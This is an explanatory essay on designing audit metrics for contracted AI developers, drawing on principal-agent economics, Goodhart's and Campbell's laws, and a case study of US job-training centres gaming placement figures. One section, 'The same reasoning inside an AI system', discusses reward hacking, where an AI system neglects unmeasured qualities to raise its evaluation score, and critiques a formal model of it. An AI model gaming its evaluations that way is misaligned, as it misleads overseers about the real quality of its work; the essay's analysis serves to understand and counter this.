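# Designing audit metrics for contracted AI developers when part of quality goes unmeasured

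## The principal, the provider and the quality no indicator records

Many organisations hire other firms to build, supply or run AI for them, and governments oversee AI developers from whom they buy nothing. In both cases, someone outside the firm has to judge its work using only what they can record, such as test scores, delivery dates and counts of reported faults. These records are never complete, and once money or permission depends on them, the firm has a reason to put its effort into what is recorded. Economists studied this problem long before anyone bought AI, mostly in the work of teachers, factory workers and salespeople, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

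Suppose a public agency hires a firm to build a system that sorts disability claims into those it can approve at once and those an official should read. To measure accuracy, the agency sets aside 2,000 old claims whose right outcome it knows (a test set), runs the system on them and counts how often it is right. The resulting score barely reflects performance on rare cases. If one kind of claim turns up once in a thousand, the test set holds about two of them, and a system that gets both wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point. The test also doesn't measure upkeep, which is the work needed to adjust the system when the benefit rules change, or whether the firm will be honest about defects it finds after delivery.

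The agency in this example is the *principal*, the party that wants the work done and oversees it. The firm is the *provider*. Economists usually call the provider the "agent", but in AI that word now tends to mean a program that acts on its own. Accuracy on the test set is an *indicator*, or metric, which is a recorded quantity that somebody uses to judge, pay or certify a provider. *Unmeasured quality* is whatever the agency values in the system that no indicator records.

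The agency could try to write the missing qualities into the contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons why this rarely works. The parties fail to foresee every circumstance, and terms for those they do foresee are expensive to draft and enforce. Some facts are clear to one party but impossible to prove in court. A party that privately knows of a gap in the contract may also keep quiet, because raising it would reveal what it knows and make the deal worth less to it. This last reason bears directly on honesty about faults. The paper is mainly about how to specify goals for an AI system, which it treats as a parallel problem, but the list comes from research on ordinary human contracts and fits a software purchase at least as well.

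An indicator can also mislead about what it does record. *Noise* is variation in an indicator that the provider's effort does not cause. A system that is right 90% of the time in the long run will score between about 88.7% and 91.3% on nineteen out of twenty test sets of 2,000 claims, simply because the claims differ from set to set. *Distortion* is the gap between what raises the indicator and what raises the value of the work. For example, more tuning on common claims raises the score, but clear documentation doesn't, though the agency may need it more. A test set ten times as large would cut the noise by about two thirds but would not reduce this distortion. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterises performance measures by much the same two properties. The "risk" in its title fits noise, which makes a provider's pay depend partly on chance.

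*Gaming* means raising an indicator in ways that add little or nothing to the value of the work. If a garage pays its mechanics per completed repair, they have a reason to find repairs that the car does not need. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of American law schools, which have cut their full-time intake to lift median entrance scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to climb a magazine's ranking. The paper also counts as gaming any shift of effort away from valuable work that is hard to measure. The narrower sense is more useful to a buyer, because a firm that does real work on what its customer rewards has not faked anything, and the buyer needs different checks for it. The paper adds that gaming does more harm when the provider knows the environment better than the principal does, since the principal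 then has trouble predicting what form it will take. An AI developer usually does know more, because it has seen the training data and the failed versions, while the buyer has seen only a score.

### Four relationships, with and without a contract

A *contracted developer* builds a system to the principal's order, as in the benefits example. The principal can write the acceptance test, tie payment to it and ask for access to the code. This arrangement gives the principal more freedom to choose its indicators than any other. The principal can also choose not to contract out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) cites studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where some aspects of performance were hard to measure. An agency whose most important requirements can't be measured might likewise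 develop its system in-house.

A *software vendor* sells a finished product to many customers. The contract is typically a licence on the vendor's standard terms, so a single buyer seldom has much say over the indicators. The buyer compares whatever figures the vendor publishes or the law requires somebody to produce. An employer shopping for a program that ranks job applicants is in this position.

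A *host* runs a model that another company developed and sells access to it. The principal is the developer, whose name is on the model and who wants customers to get the model it released. Whether the two companies have a contract depends on whether the developer has published the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a host needs to run the model. If the weights are private, a host can lawfully get them only by agreement. If they are published, a host can download them under a public licence, and the two companies may never have negotiated or exchanged money. The host's customers do have a contract with it, and can also act as principals.

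A *supervised developer* answers to a regulator that has no contract with it and does not pay for its work. The regulator can instead grant or withhold permission to sell, impose fines, or publish results, any of which can matter more to a firm than a fee. *Incentive strength* is the general term for how much of a provider's pay, certification or business depends on an indicator, and it can be very high even when no money passes between the parties.

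The lack of a contract changes how gaps get filled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that courts and custom add implied terms to ordinary contracts. For example, a worker hired to carry boxes across a room walks around a vase that nobody mentioned. A supervised developer instead owes the regulator what the law requires, and a firm can satisfy a precisely worded rule while missing its purpose. Some legal scholars favour vaguer standards for that reason. In any of these relationships, the principal may also rely on an *outside auditor*, a person or body independent of both sides, whose own incentives then also matter.

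### How an indicator can rise while the work gets worse

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when a job has several parts, pay not only makes people work harder but also directs their attention among the parts. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more goods of lower quality if volume is easy to count and quality is not. A simple calculation shows how this happens without anyone cheating.

In a simple example, a provider divides 10 units of effort, say ten engineer-months, between improving accuracy on the test set and handling rare cases. The principal values the two tasks equally but measures only the first. Each task yields the square root of the effort put into it, so early months on a task achieve more than later ones. If the provider spends *a* units on the measured task and the rest on the other, the value of its work to the principal is √*a* + √(10 − *a*).

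Now let the measured task count *w* times as much as the other for the provider, because its fee or its next contract depends on it. The provider then maximises *w*√*a* + √(10 − *a*). It stops shifting effort when one more unit would earn it the same on either task:

*w* / (2√*a*) = 1 / (2√(10 − *a*)), which gives *a* / (10 − *a*) = *w*².

So the ratio of effort between the two tasks is the square of their relative weight. If both tasks count equally, the provider splits its effort evenly. If one counts twice as much as the other, it gets four times the effort, and if it counts four times as much, it gets sixteen times the effort.

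| Weight on the measured task | Effort on measured and unmeasured task | Measured output | Unmeasured output | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 9.41 and 0.59 | 3.07 | 0.77 | 3.83 |

From the top row to the bottom, the indicator rises by 37% while the value of the work falls by 14%. A principal that looked only at measured output would think its incentive was working well, and might strengthen it. The loss also grows with each doubling of the weight. The first doubling lowers the total value by 5%, and the second lowers the remaining value by nearly 10%.

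The arithmetic holds effort fixed at 10 units, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. Holmstrom and Milgrom let the agent choose how hard to work, and stronger pay may well increase effort. To bring the total back to 4.47, the provider would need 11.1 units of effort at double weight and 13.6 at fourfold weight. A firm with idle staff might easily find the one extra unit, but an increase of more than a third would be harder. The formal theory of how to choose an indicator, and how much pay to attach to it, weighs this gain in effort against the loss from its misdirection.

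The two tasks must also compete for effort. They do in Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, where the agent's cost depends only on its total effort, so a higher reward for one task draws some effort away from the others. Some pairs of tasks in AI development won't compete this way. Cleaner training data, for instance, could improve a system on both common and rare claims, and a provider chasing the test score would then unintentionally improve the unmeasured part too.

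### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is the generalisation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, first wrote it as a joking footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He and his colleagues had found a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relation for the broad measure of money had failed. Goodhart attributed much of this to the new rules, which had set banks competing for deposits, while critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart had also noticed that, in most developed countries, the relation broke down worst for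 whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities.

The law also applies to the provider with 10 units of effort. As long as both tasks count equally, the total value of its work is twice its measured output, whether it has 5 units of effort or 50. A principal that noticed this regularity might start to reward measured output heavily. With a fourfold weight on measured output, the principal would see a measured output of 3.07 and expect a total value of 6.14, but the actual total would be 3.83.

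Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will damage the activity it was supposed to track. The American psychologist Donald Campbell put forward several versions of the law from 1969 on, and admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal. In one anecdote, police forces were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve, and some officers recorded complaints only after solving them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell's examples go further than Goodhart's point that a relation stops being reliable, because in this case the use of a statistic also made the courts' sentencing less just.

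### Neglect and falsification

People cite both laws for two kinds of conduct that a principal should keep apart. One is neglect: the provider does real work on whatever the principal measures and lets the rest slide. The indicator is then perfectly truthful. This is what happens in the effort-splitting example, and it is what opponents of test-based pay for teachers expected. As Holmstrom and Milgrom report the dispute, these critics thought teachers would drill the basic skills in the exams and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (That was a prediction in a policy argument, and they offer it as an illustration of their model, not as a finding.)

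The other is falsified measurement, in which the recorded figure is untrue. A footnote in the same paper describes a case from 1989, when a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students answers to the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Higher scores obtained that way do not show that students learned more. Falsification is the clearest form of gaming, while neglect is not gaming in the narrow sense of the word.

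Falsified measurements and neglect of unmeasured quality can require different checks. A *back-check*, an independent repeat of a sample of measurements, will expose an invented or altered figure. But if the developer of the agency's benefits system has reported its accuracy truthfully while neglecting rare claims, an auditor who repeats the accuracy test will get the same result. To address the neglect, the agency has to measure something else or make less depend on what it already measures.

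Some conduct falls in between. Around 1970 the schools of Texarkana, in the American South, hired outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and agreed to pay them according to the pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions that would be on the final test, until an outside evaluator found out. They argued that the agreed goal had been higher scores on that one test, and by the letter of the contract they had a point. The arrangement looks a lot like the purchase of an AI system, where an outside firm earns a fee that depends on a score and knows what is in the exam. A *held-out test*, whose items the provider has not seen and cannot prepare for one by one, would have prevented this. It would not have settled whether the contractors were allowed to drill pupils on similar questions from other tests, which was still disputed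 in the mid-1970s.

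## How to choose an indicator and how much pay to attach to it

A principal that pays by results, as the Texarkana schools did, has to decide which result to record and how much money should depend on it. Economists have a small model that gives exact answers to both questions under its assumptions. Baker used a model of this kind to separate distortion from risk, and *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) presents the algebra compactly.

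### The rule for a single indicator

A provider divides its effort among several tasks, and *e* lists the amount that goes into each. If *f* lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal, the work is worth *f*·*e*, the sum of each task's effort times its value per unit. The indicator is *g*·*e* plus noise with variance *s*², where *g* lists the points that a unit of effort on each task adds to the score. For the benefits agency, tuning on common claims has a high entry in both *f* and *g*, while documentation has a nonzero entry in *f* but a zero in *g*.

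The provider receives a fixed fee plus an amount *b* for each point. Effort costs it half the sum of the squares, so every further unit on a task costs more than the one before. An extra unit on a task earns *b* times that task's entry in *g*, and the provider stops when the extra cost has caught up with the extra pay. This gives

*e* = *bg*.

This formula does not include *f*, which represents what the principal values. The principal can make the provider work harder by raising *b*, but the mix of tasks depends only on *g*, so changing the mix requires a different indicator.

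A provider that dislikes uncertain pay wants compensation for the noise. The model sets this cost at ½*rb*²*s*², where *r* measures the provider's aversion to risk. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk, is then

*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(*g*·*g* + *rs*²).

It is largest when

*b* = *f*·*g* / (*g*·*g* + *rs*²), which gives a surplus of ½(*f*·*g*)² / (*g*·*g* + *rs*²).

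The fixed fee settles how the two sides share the surplus and has no effect on effort.

Suppose the principal values two tasks equally, so *f* = (1, 1). If it could dictate effort, it would ask for one unit of each. That work would be worth 2 and cost 1, so the highest possible surplus is 1. The table gives the best pay rate and resulting surplus for five indicators. In the last row, the provider can also raise the score by a third activity that is worth nothing, which is gaming in the narrow sense.

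| Indicator | *rs*² | Best *b* | Effort on tasks one and two | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, task one only: *g* = (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Noisy, both tasks: *g* = (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Noisier, both tasks: *g* = (1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact, task two at half strength: *g* = (1, 0.5) | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 and 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Exact, task one only, open to gaming | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 and 0, plus 0.50 on gaming | 0.25 |

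### A broad, noisy indicator can beat a narrow, exact one

The benefits agency might well face the choice in the first two rows. It could score the system on a very large set of common claims, which would measure one part of the job almost exactly. Or it could have officials read a small random sample of finished cases and rate everything they care about, including how the system handled odd claims and whether its explanations made sense. The second indicator is noisy, because two panels would give somewhat different ratings, but it still produces a third more surplus than the first. The two produce equal surplus only when *rs*² reaches 2.

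In Budde's version of the algebra, the surplus equals the highest possible surplus multiplied by two fractions. One measures alignment, (*f*·*g*)² / ((*f*·*f*)(*g*·*g*)), which is the squared cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*. The other measures precision, *g*·*g* / (*g*·*g* + *rs*²). The exact, narrow indicator has perfect precision but an alignment of one half, while the noisy, broad indicator has perfect alignment but a precision of two thirds. Adding test items raises only precision, so more data on common claims cannot lift the narrow indicator above 0.50.

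Even partial coverage helps. An indicator that responds to the second task at half strength already reaches 0.90, so adding a modest number of rare claims to the test set and giving them extra weight in the score could be worth more than adding thousands of common claims. Gaming, however, halves both the best pay rate and the surplus in the last row, even though the indicator there contains no noise.

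The agency can also use both kinds of indicator. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal can set each pay rate separately if the tasks do not interact and each has its own indicator with independent noise. With an exact indicator for task one and a noisy one for task two (*rs*² = 1), the agency should pay 1 per point on the first and 0.5 on the second. The surplus is then 0.75, more than with either indicator alone.

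I would not put much faith in the precise size of the risk term, and neither does the empirical literature.

 

The model predicts weaker incentive pay where outcomes are more uncertain. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, surveyed studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees and did not find that pattern consistently. A large company may also be much less averse to risk than a single worker. With no risk aversion (*r* = 0), the noisy, broad indicator yields the full surplus of 1, while the narrow one still yields 0.50. Distortion remains a problem even without risk aversion. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews six models from the 1990s that all omit risk aversion, including models of "get what you pay for" problems. The case for a broad indicator is therefore stronger when the principal is contracting with a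 large AI developer.

A practical weakness of broad indicators is that they often rest on judgement. A court can check a test score, but it can't easily check whether officials found an explanation helpful, so an agency that promised a bonus for good explanations could refuse to pay it. The promise is credible only if the agency would lose more from a damaged relationship with the developer than it would save by not paying. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that better objective measures can justify more weight on subjective ones, because they make the continuing relationship more valuable. But if objective measures alone would give the agency a good enough contract, it loses little by breaking its promise, and the subjective bonus is no longer credible.

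### When tasks compete and when they help each other

In the model so far, paying for task one does not harm task two. The provider neglects task two at every pay rate, because nobody pays for it and work on one task doesn't make the other harder or easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead assume that the provider does some work without extra pay and that effort on one task can make the other harder or easier.

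To see how much this matters, suppose the provider in the example would put half a unit of effort into the unmeasured task for no extra pay, perhaps out of professional pride or concern for its reputation. The indicator is exact and covers only the measured task. In one version the tasks compete, so each unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by half a unit. In the other they help each other, so each unit of measured effort increases unmeasured effort by half a unit.

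| Pay per point | Tasks compete: measured and unmeasured effort | Surplus | Tasks help: measured and unmeasured effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.67 and 1.33 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 and 0 | 0.38 | 2.33 and 1.67 | 2.67 |

A unit of measured work is worth 1 to the principal. When the tasks compete, the best pay rate is 0.5, which is that value minus the value of the unmeasured work displaced. A rate of 1 would be worse than no performance pay at all. When the tasks help each other, the best rate is 1.5, more than the measured work itself is worth, because the principal also gets some unmeasured work with it.

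Measured and unmeasured work can compete for effort so strongly that the best pay rate for the indicator is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can easily tell whether the job finished on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the contractor's cost depends only on total effort and that the job is worthless if no effort goes into the unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for speed then draws all effort into speed, and the owner ends up with nothing of value. A fixed fee is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They think this helps explain why penalties for lateness are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and surprisingly rare in home remodelling. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would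 void any deadline.

The result depends on the contractor doing a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and being willing to divide it as the owner wishes. That may hold for a developer that hopes for a renewal or cares about its reputation. A fixed fee would buy very little from a firm that expects no further business and would cut its effort to the contractual minimum.

Principals cannot always choose weak incentives. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole model employers that compete for talented staff and find that competition drives up performance pay. Effort then moves away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation, and the resulting loss can be larger than under a single employer. Buyers that compete for a few sought-after AI developers might drive up performance pay in the same way.

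Where pay is a poor instrument, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest redesigning the jobs so that one contains the easily measured tasks and has strong incentives, while another contains the rest and has weak ones. The benefits agency could pay one firm by results to improve accuracy on common claims and pay another a flat fee to look for rare failures and maintain the documentation. This only works if the tasks can be separated, which may be difficult here because a firm that finds a rare failure may need to retrain the system that the other firm is tuning.

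Budde shows that *f* and *g* alone are not enough to rank indicators, because what matters is how closely the effort an indicator produces matches the effort the principal wants, and that also depends on the provider's costs. In one example the principal values only the first of two tasks, and work on either lowers the provider's cost of doing the other. One indicator tracks the first task alone, while a second responds equally to both and has twice the noise variance. By the usual measures the two are equally precise, but the second is badly aligned, with a score of one half. However, the ideal plan already includes some work on the second task, because it lowers the cost of the first. Once Budde accounts for this, the second indicator's alignment rises to three quarters. It also carries less risk, so despite its distortion it is the better choice when the provider is sufficiently risk-averse.

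### A contractor who keeps the savings

A contractor has a strong incentive to cut costs even without a bonus, because it keeps whatever it saves. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, use this to analyze when a government should hire a contractor rather than use its own employees. In their model, a manager can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, but the cost cuts also lower quality. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, and the contract is too vague to forbid the cuts.

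Ownership then determines who needs permission to make a change. A contractor can cut costs without asking and keeps the full saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. To earn anything from improving quality, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. An employee needs permission for both kinds of change and gets at most half of the net gain, or less if the government could carry out the idea with somebody else. As a result, a contractor cuts costs too far and improves quality too little, while an employee does too little of both.

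For example, suppose *x* units of effort on cost-cutting save 4√*x*, *y* units on improvement add 4√*y* to quality, and each dollar saved lowers quality by *θ* dollars. The contractor ignores *θ* and always puts 4 units into cost-cutting. If *θ* is 0.5, the ideal amount is 1 unit. The contractor saves 8, but the lost quality and the effort also total 8, so the net gain from the cuts is zero. An employee whom the government can't replace puts in only a quarter of a unit and produces a net gain of 0.75.

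Adding in the quality improvements, the contractor is the better choice as long as each dollar saved destroys less than about 33 cents of quality. If the government could keep half the gains from an employee's ideas after replacing that employee, the employee has less reason to try, and the threshold rises to about 63 cents. These thresholds depend on the functions in the example, but the conditions behind them are general:

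| | Contractor is better | In-house provision is better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to quality from cost cuts | Small | Large enough to cancel most of the savings |
| Other condition | None, if the harm is small enough | Quality improvements matter little, or employees have nearly as much reason as a contractor to make them |

A contractor is also better if there is little scope for cost-cutting and employees have weak incentives to improve quality. The contractor is cheaper in every case, but its quality may be higher or lower, so the principal can't judge the choice by price alone.

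Hart and colleagues apply the model to American prisons, where private operators were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. The contracts could be very detailed, but they were vague about the use of force and the quality of staff. Most of the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons required a written policy and left its content to the operator. A state comparison in Tennessee counted 214 injuries in a private prison over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 in two public ones. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it covers only three prisons and the state attributed the gap to possible differences in reporting. Hart and colleagues found no systematic studies of quality.

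The case for contracting out is stronger for refuse collection and weapons than for prisons. Hiring cheaper refuse workers does little harm, and a buyer of weapons can write precise performance requirements while leaving the supplier a strong reason to invent. An AI system could resemble either weapons or prisons. If the agency mainly worries about accuracy on common claims, the system is more like weapons, because the agency can put that accuracy in the contract and benefit from the developer's ingenuity. If it worries more about rare claims, the system is more like a prison, because the developer could save money by hiring fewer people to check training data without breaching the contract. Competition helps when customers can judge quality and leave, but it helps much less when they can't see the damage or would have to rebuild everything to change supplier.

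The model also applies to supervised developers to some extent because, as Hart and colleagues note, any regulatory policy can be read as an incomplete contract. But a regulator usually can't bring the work in-house, so the lesson for it is narrower. It should look hardest at where a developer can save money without breaking a rule.

### The same reasoning inside an AI system

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask argument to machines by treating a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training, as a kind of contract. If it is easy to reward a self-driving car for reaching its destination quickly but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge, the designer may do better with a deliberately weak reward for speed, or none. They also borrow an old remedy for incentive problems, selling the business to the person who runs it. For a system that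 tags photographs, the equivalent would be to reward wider results, such as whether users stay with the network, as well as correct tags. In Baker's model, that replaces a narrow *g* with a broad one.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to turn the argument into a prediction. They assume that a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities and that its evaluation covers only some of them. For each quality, *w* is its value to the principal and *m* is its weight in the evaluation. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's real aims. The distortion index is the weight the system in effect gives a quality, divided by its true value:

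*D* = *λm*/*w* + (1 − *λ*) for a measured quality, and *D* = 1 − *λ* for an unmeasured one.

Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index. Since the budget is fixed, any effort the evaluation shifts to measured qualities is taken from others, and Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured quality gets less effort than it should. This generalizes the example of splitting 10 units of effort. They credit the basic result to Holmstrom and Milgrom and present the index as new, because a developer can often calculate *m* directly from a reward model, the program that scores a system's answers in training.

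They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and fifty tools form 1,225, and each pair can go wrong in its own way. If every tool and every pair needs one check, a developer that can run five checks per tool completes 91% of the checks needed for ten tools but only 20% of those needed for fifty. But this calculation assumes every pair is equally important. A developer that checks the few combinations likely to cause serious harm could cover most of what matters with a small share of the checks.

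The proof is sound for the model, but the model doesn't support the word "inevitable". The broad indicator *g* = (1, 1) is a single number, yet a provider that tries to raise it divides its effort exactly as the principal would like. Wang and Huang argue that one number can control effort in only one direction and leaves the rest of quality uncontrolled, but their result requires some qualities to have no effect on the evaluation at all. Real scores will rarely match the principal's values perfectly, so some distortion is likely, but it may be small.

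The claim also depends on the fixed budget. If a provider can hire more people, and the evaluation adds to its existing reasons for good work without replacing them, the provider can do more measured work while keeping its unmeasured work the same. The claim is weaker still when tasks help each other. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce neglect but hold that they can't remove it. In the earlier example of such tasks, however, the ideal effort on the unmeasured task is 2.67 units, and any pay rate above 3 pushes the provider past that. High enough pay can therefore end neglect, though wastefully.

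Ranking risks by the index also requires care, because with a fixed budget of effort an index means something only in comparison with the others. Wang and Huang's claim that an index above 1 means too much effort on a quality can therefore fail. Suppose that three qualities have equal value, that output is the square root of effort, and that the indices are 1.1, 2.5 and 0.5. With 10 units of effort, the ideal is 3.3 for each quality. The provider instead puts in 1.6, 8.1 and 0.3, so the first quality gets only about half the ideal effort despite an index above 1. If the qualities differ in value, one with a higher index may even get less effort than a more valuable one with a lower index.

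### Could a principal compute the index for a company?

For a reward model, the developer can list the qualities it cares about, ask experts what each is worth, and measure how the score changes with each quality. It can estimate *λ* by running the system with and without the evaluation and comparing the results.

A company is much harder to measure. The benefits agency can read the fee formula in its own contract, but a good score may also win the developer other customers. The agency doesn't know what each kind of work costs the developer, and Budde's example shows that costs can reverse the ranking of two indicators. Its own officials may also disagree about how much documentation is worth compared with accuracy. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992), the best contract depends on the statistical relationship between the indicator and the principal's objective,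 which an agency can estimate only if it sometimes observes the objective.

The largest gap is *λ*, because nobody can run the same company twice. The agency could instead compare work that the developer expected to be scored with similar work that the agency later selected, without warning, for expert review. A large difference in quality would suggest that the indicator was driving the developer's effort. The agency would have to pay for the expert review, which must cover qualities that the ordinary score leaves out.

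All unmeasured qualities have the same index, 1 − *λ*, so even a perfect estimate of *λ* wouldn't help the agency decide whether to inspect rare claims or documentation first. For that, the agency needs to judge how much harm neglecting each would do, which it can do without computing the index.

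## US job training, where providers were judged by placement figures

Few principals observe the full value of the work they pay for, but the US Department of Labor came close. From the early 1980s it judged local job-training centres by how many of their trainees had jobs. Later in the decade it paid for a large randomised experiment to measure how much the training helped. Researchers could therefore compare the placement figures with the training's real benefit.

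The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA) created what was then the largest federal training programme for disadvantaged workers, which ran until 2000. Congress wanted it to raise trainees' employment and earnings and make them less dependent on welfare. The programme could afford to serve fewer than 3% of the people who qualified, as Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues note in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), so local centres had a lot of choice about whom to admit.

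### Who judged whom, and on what

The Department of Labor was the principal, at the top of a long chain. It gave money to the states, which passed it on to about 620 local agencies, each with a monopoly in its area. Some agencies trained people themselves, but most hired vendors such as community colleges, charities and private firms. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) points out that everyone in this chain could have their own aims. A state might want to fill its community colleges, for example, while a local government might give many voters a little training instead of giving fewer people enough.

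The department chose the main indicators. The states decided how much weight each one carried and how results turned into money, and they could add indicators of their own. In the early years there were four for adults:

- the employment rate at exit, which is the share of people leaving the programme during the year who had a job on the day they officially left
- the same rate for welfare recipients
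- the average hourly wage at exit of those who had jobs
- the cost per placement, which is the centre's spending on adults divided by the number who had jobs at exit

None of these figures shows what trainees would have earned without the training. Someone who would have found the same job anyway counted as a success. In one sample of 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they enrolled. Many of them still had the same job when they left the programme and counted as placements.

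To win an award, a centre had to meet a standard for each indicator, or for enough of them. According to *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011), the department started for most indicators from a level that three quarters of centres had recently exceeded, which was 62.4% for the employment rate in 1987, and then adjusted it for local conditions. Each percentage point of unemployment above the national average lowered a centre's standard by about 0.6 points, and each extra percentage point of welfare recipients among its trainees lowered it by about 0.3.

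The awards averaged 7% of a centre's training budget, though one centre received 57%. Staff rarely got any of this money; in a survey of 30 centres, only three administrators said they used awards for bonuses. But an award paid for more training, gave the local mayor an achievement to publicise and helped managers' reputations, so the incentive was stronger than the sums suggest. Many states paid the whole award to any centre that met its standards, so just meeting them was very valuable and exceeding them earned nothing more.

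### Raising the placement rate by waiting

The simplest way for a centre to raise its employment rate was to delay closing the cases of trainees who had no job. Suppose ten trainees finish a course and six have jobs. If the centre closes all ten cases, it reports a rate of 60%. If it closes only the six and leaves the other four open, it reports 100%, although the trainees have learned nothing more and no more of them have found jobs.

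Under JTPA's predecessor, centres kept some trainees enrolled long after their training had ended. That programme introduced similar indicators in its last years but did not attach money to them. According to Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, the department noticed that some trainees stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with a programme. Under JTPA, it therefore made centres close a case once the trainee had gone 90 days without training.

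This put an end to indefinite delay but left a window of 90 days. A centre that wanted the highest possible rate would use it as follows:

1. If a trainee has a job on the last day of training, close the case at once. About a quarter of trainees with jobs at exit no longer held the same job three months later, so waiting was risky.
2. If a trainee has no job, keep the case open and close it on the first day of any job that turns up.
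3. If no job has turned up after 90 days, close the case and accept the failure.

If two of the four jobless trainees in the example find work within the window, the centre reports eight out of ten. The figure stays at eight even if some of the original six have since lost their jobs.

The centre could also choose the year in which its failures counted. Suppose its standard is 60% and, on the last day of the year, it has closed 100 cases and has 20 jobless trainees still within the window. If 75 of the 100 had jobs, the centre can close all 20 cases and still report 62.5%. If 66 had jobs, it can close ten, report exactly 60%, and carry the other ten into the next year. If only 50 had jobs, it has already lost the award, so it closes all 20 to keep them out of the next year's figures.

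Actual centres behaved much like this. In a chapter of the book by Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke use data from the experiment to estimate that the choice of exit dates raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. That alone doesn't prove gaming, because a centre might keep a case open while it helps someone look for work. But at the end of the year, centres closed jobless trainees' cases sooner if the centres were far above or far below their standard than if they were close to it, which is much harder to explain innocently.

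Courty and Marschke found that training raised earnings less at the centres that manipulated exit dates most. This alone is weak evidence, since a badly run centre might both train people poorly and manipulate its records. They also found that centres were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and that people who trained in June gained less. Staff seem to have spent time on the year-end figures that they would otherwise have spent on trainees. If so, the department could not have fixed the problem just by discounting everyone's figures.

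### Choosing applicants who were easy to place

A centre could also raise its figures by choosing trainees who were already likely to find work. Suppose training would lift one applicant's chance of having a job from 80% to 85%, and another's from 20% to 45%. Enrolling the first applicant would do more for the centre's employment rate, even though the second would gain far more from the training. Critics of the programme called this kind of selection "cream skimming" and feared it from the start.

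There is good evidence that some of it happened. Carolyn Heinrich studied a centre in Illinois whose caseworkers said they gave the standards little weight when choosing trainees. She found that they nevertheless favoured people who were likely to get jobs.

However, staff decisions had less effect on who took part than critics assumed. Heckman and Smith examined each stage of entry into the programme: eligibility, awareness, application and enrolment. Most of the differences in participation between eligible demographic groups came from people's own choices and whether they had heard of the programme. The characteristics that made people easy to place also made them more likely to know about the programme and apply.

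Selection also seems to have done less harm than critics feared, because the benefit of training didn't vary much with how employable people were. Among women, training added roughly $800 to earnings over 18 months for nearly everyone between the 20th and 90th percentiles of earnings. It added nothing for the bottom fifth, who earned nothing with or without it. This estimate assumes that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings, which nobody can verify.

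Women on welfare are the clearest exception. Over 30 months, training raised their earnings by about $3,600, while other women's earnings fell by about $950, so a centre that avoided welfare recipients would have turned away those who gained most. But the gap was small at 18 months, and the 30-month sample included far fewer people.

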